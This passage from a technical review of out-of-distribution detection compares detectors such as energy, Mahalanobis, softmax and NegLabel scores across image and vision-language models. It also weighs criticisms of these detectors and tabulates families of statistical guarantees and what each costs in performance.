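Two networks with the same architecture can rank the detectors differently. Müller and Hein tested a ResNet-50 on those three collections plus SSB-hard and NINCO, and the energy score missed 95.9% of the images on average, while the Mahalanobis score missed 49.5%. The two extra collections cannot explain the reversal, because even if the energy score had missed every image in them, it would still have missed 93% of the images in the other three. The two networks were presumably trained differently.

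The relative Mahalanobis score is often more reliable than the ordinary one on ImageNet. It fits one more Gaussian to the features of all classes together and compares an input's distance under the two models. This is a version of the density ratio that Le Lan and Dinh recommend, with the pooled ID data as background. In *Mining the Shadows* (2026), the near-OOD AUROC was 0.62 for the ordinary Mahalanobis score and 0.83 for the relative one, but it was also 0.83 for the maximum softmax probability.

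The ranking also reversed for the Gram score, which was among the weakest in both of these ImageNet comparisons. In *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images, the Gram score missed an average of 14.0% of outliers, while ViM, a score that combines features and logits, missed 26.9%.

De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, compared seven detectors for vision-language models on 17 ID datasets. Every detector missed more than 80% of outliers on at least one dataset. They also compared three models across 13 settings, and in seven of these, changing only the model changed which detector was best.

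They explain many of the reversals with two quantities. "Level" is an image's similarity to its best-matching class name, and "sharpness" is how far this similarity exceeds the average over all names. An image with similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 to three names has the same sharpness as one with 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, but a higher level. Softmax probabilities don't depend on the level, so they are the same for both images. In CUB-200, a dataset of bird species, outliers differ from ID images mainly in level, and a softmax score missed 23% of them, while the highest similarity alone missed 2%. On ImageNet, sharpness is more useful, and the softmax score does better.

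How well negative labels work depends just as much on the dataset. Compared with the softmax score, NegLabel with WordNet labels lowered the miss rate by 13.1 percentage points on ImageNet but raised it by 6.8 on CIFAR-100 and 38.4 on handwritten digits. The method selected nearly the same negative labels for each dataset, and these suited the outliers in the ImageNet tests much better than those in the other tests.

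De la Jara and colleagues combine a detector's score, the level and the sharpness by converting each to a percentile of the ID data and using the lowest of the three. This reduced the average miss rate of the softmax score from 42.6% to 30.5%. They set the threshold on separate ID data, so a conformal guarantee on false alarms could apply to the combined score.

### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

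Li and colleagues argue that small improvements cannot fix the usual detectors, because they measure something other than whether an input is OOD. Logit-based scores measure how uncertain the classifier is about the label, and feature-based scores measure how far the input's features are from those of the training data. A classifier for cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane "dog" if the aeroplane shares the features that distinguish dogs from cats.

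In their experiments, logit-based scores made errors on both ID and OOD images. Classifiers are uncertain about ImageNet photographs with several correct labels, even though these photographs are ID, and the scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The scores also did little better than chance on the "striped" images in Textures, because the classifier was as confident about them as about ID images.

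Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the "striped" images often show zebras, which are an ImageNet class, so accepting those images is correct. Li and colleagues also tested a language model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, and it accepted more than 95% of examples from SNLI. SNLI is a different dataset for the same task, so the model may label many of these examples correctly. A detector meant to identify data from a new source should still flag them, but one meant to prevent wrong predictions should accept those the model labels correctly.

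The argument about feature distance is stronger. Li and colleagues used known outliers to choose how many of the main directions of variation the Mahalanobis score should keep. This raised its AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average, but the number that worked best for one set of outliers made detection worse on others. This matches the earlier Gaussian calculations, in which knowing the shifted features made outliers much easier to detect.

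Several common remedies do not remove the problem. Bayesian methods and ensembles measure uncertainty about the network's parameters. That uncertainty disappears with more ID data, even though outliers still exist. An extra "anything else" class helps only when its training examples resemble future outliers. In one test, a network trained to distinguish keyboards and porcupines from cups and skyscrapers recognized bottles and cans as outliers, but not hamsters and mice. Training a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain about known outliers also reduced its accuracy on noisy or otherwise altered ID images by more than 10%.

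Two later results qualify the conclusion. The test with the outliers' correct names shows that current vision-language models already compute the features a detector needs for many near-OOD images. EVA02-L's miss rate of 1.2% on iNaturalist plants shows that an indirect measure can work very well when outliers are different enough. Neither result gives a bound for unknown outliers.

Li and colleagues recommend estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. That estimate requires an assumption or data about the outliers, so their criticism is consistent with the impossibility theorems. The criticism does not affect conformal guarantees on false alarms.

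### Guarantees compared

A team can use a strong empirical detector and still have some kinds of guarantee. Putting a conformal threshold on Mahalanobis++ or NegLabel doesn't change how the score ranks inputs, so the AUROC stays the same. Bounding the miss rate reduces performance more. The table lists the main families and the performance loss for each, measured where experiments exist and calculated otherwise.

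| Family | Error bounded | Main assumption | Data needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regions learned from ID data | Miss rate | Known gap, smooth density or convex ID region | ID examples | Calculated for a gap of 0.1: 1,660 examples in two dimensions, about $8 \times 10^{15}$ in ten |
| Gaussian score (GEM) | Average scores | Gaussian classes and outliers with one shared covariance | Labelled ID set | Almost none compared with Mahalanobis: FPR95 of 57.03% against 57.01% on CIFAR-100 |
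| Conformal thresholds | False-alarm rate or false discovery rate | Calibration data and new ID inputs are exchangeable | ID calibration set | Protection against an unlucky calibration set cut outliers found from 98.1% to 98.0% on Shuttle and from 41.7% to 9.6% on Digits |
| Subtracting clean scores from a mixture | Miss rate | Future outliers resemble those in the mixture, and the contamination rate has a known upper limit | Clean ID set and unlabelled mixture | False-alarm rates of 36% on handwritten digits and 67% on small photographs |
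| Training on a mixture (SAL) | Filtering errors and the final detector's risk | Smooth loss, and a gradient discrepancy that is large compared with the ID risk | Labelled ID set and unlabelled mixture | Accuracy of 73.7%, against 76.0% with twice as many labels |
| Certified confidence (ProoD) | Confidence near a given outlier | Changes stay within the certified radius | ID set and auxiliary outliers | No loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a certified miss rate of at least 99.9% at 5% false alarms |
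| Batch tests and Rejectron | Classification error on accepted inputs | The correct labelling rule belongs to a known class | Labelled training set and unlabelled batch | Calculated: Rejectron rejects about 12% of the shifted batch in the two-feature example |
| Recalibration without labels (CDC) | False-alarm rate | Contamination has a known upper limit, and recent inputs match the next batch | Recent unlabelled inputs | Caught 67% as many outliers as a threshold set with labelled ID data, in the median case |
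| Human feedback (ASAT) | Miss rate | The distribution of outliers stays the same | Labels for flagged inputs and a sample of accepted ones | Calculated: about 33,000 labelled outliers before the detector can accept its first input |
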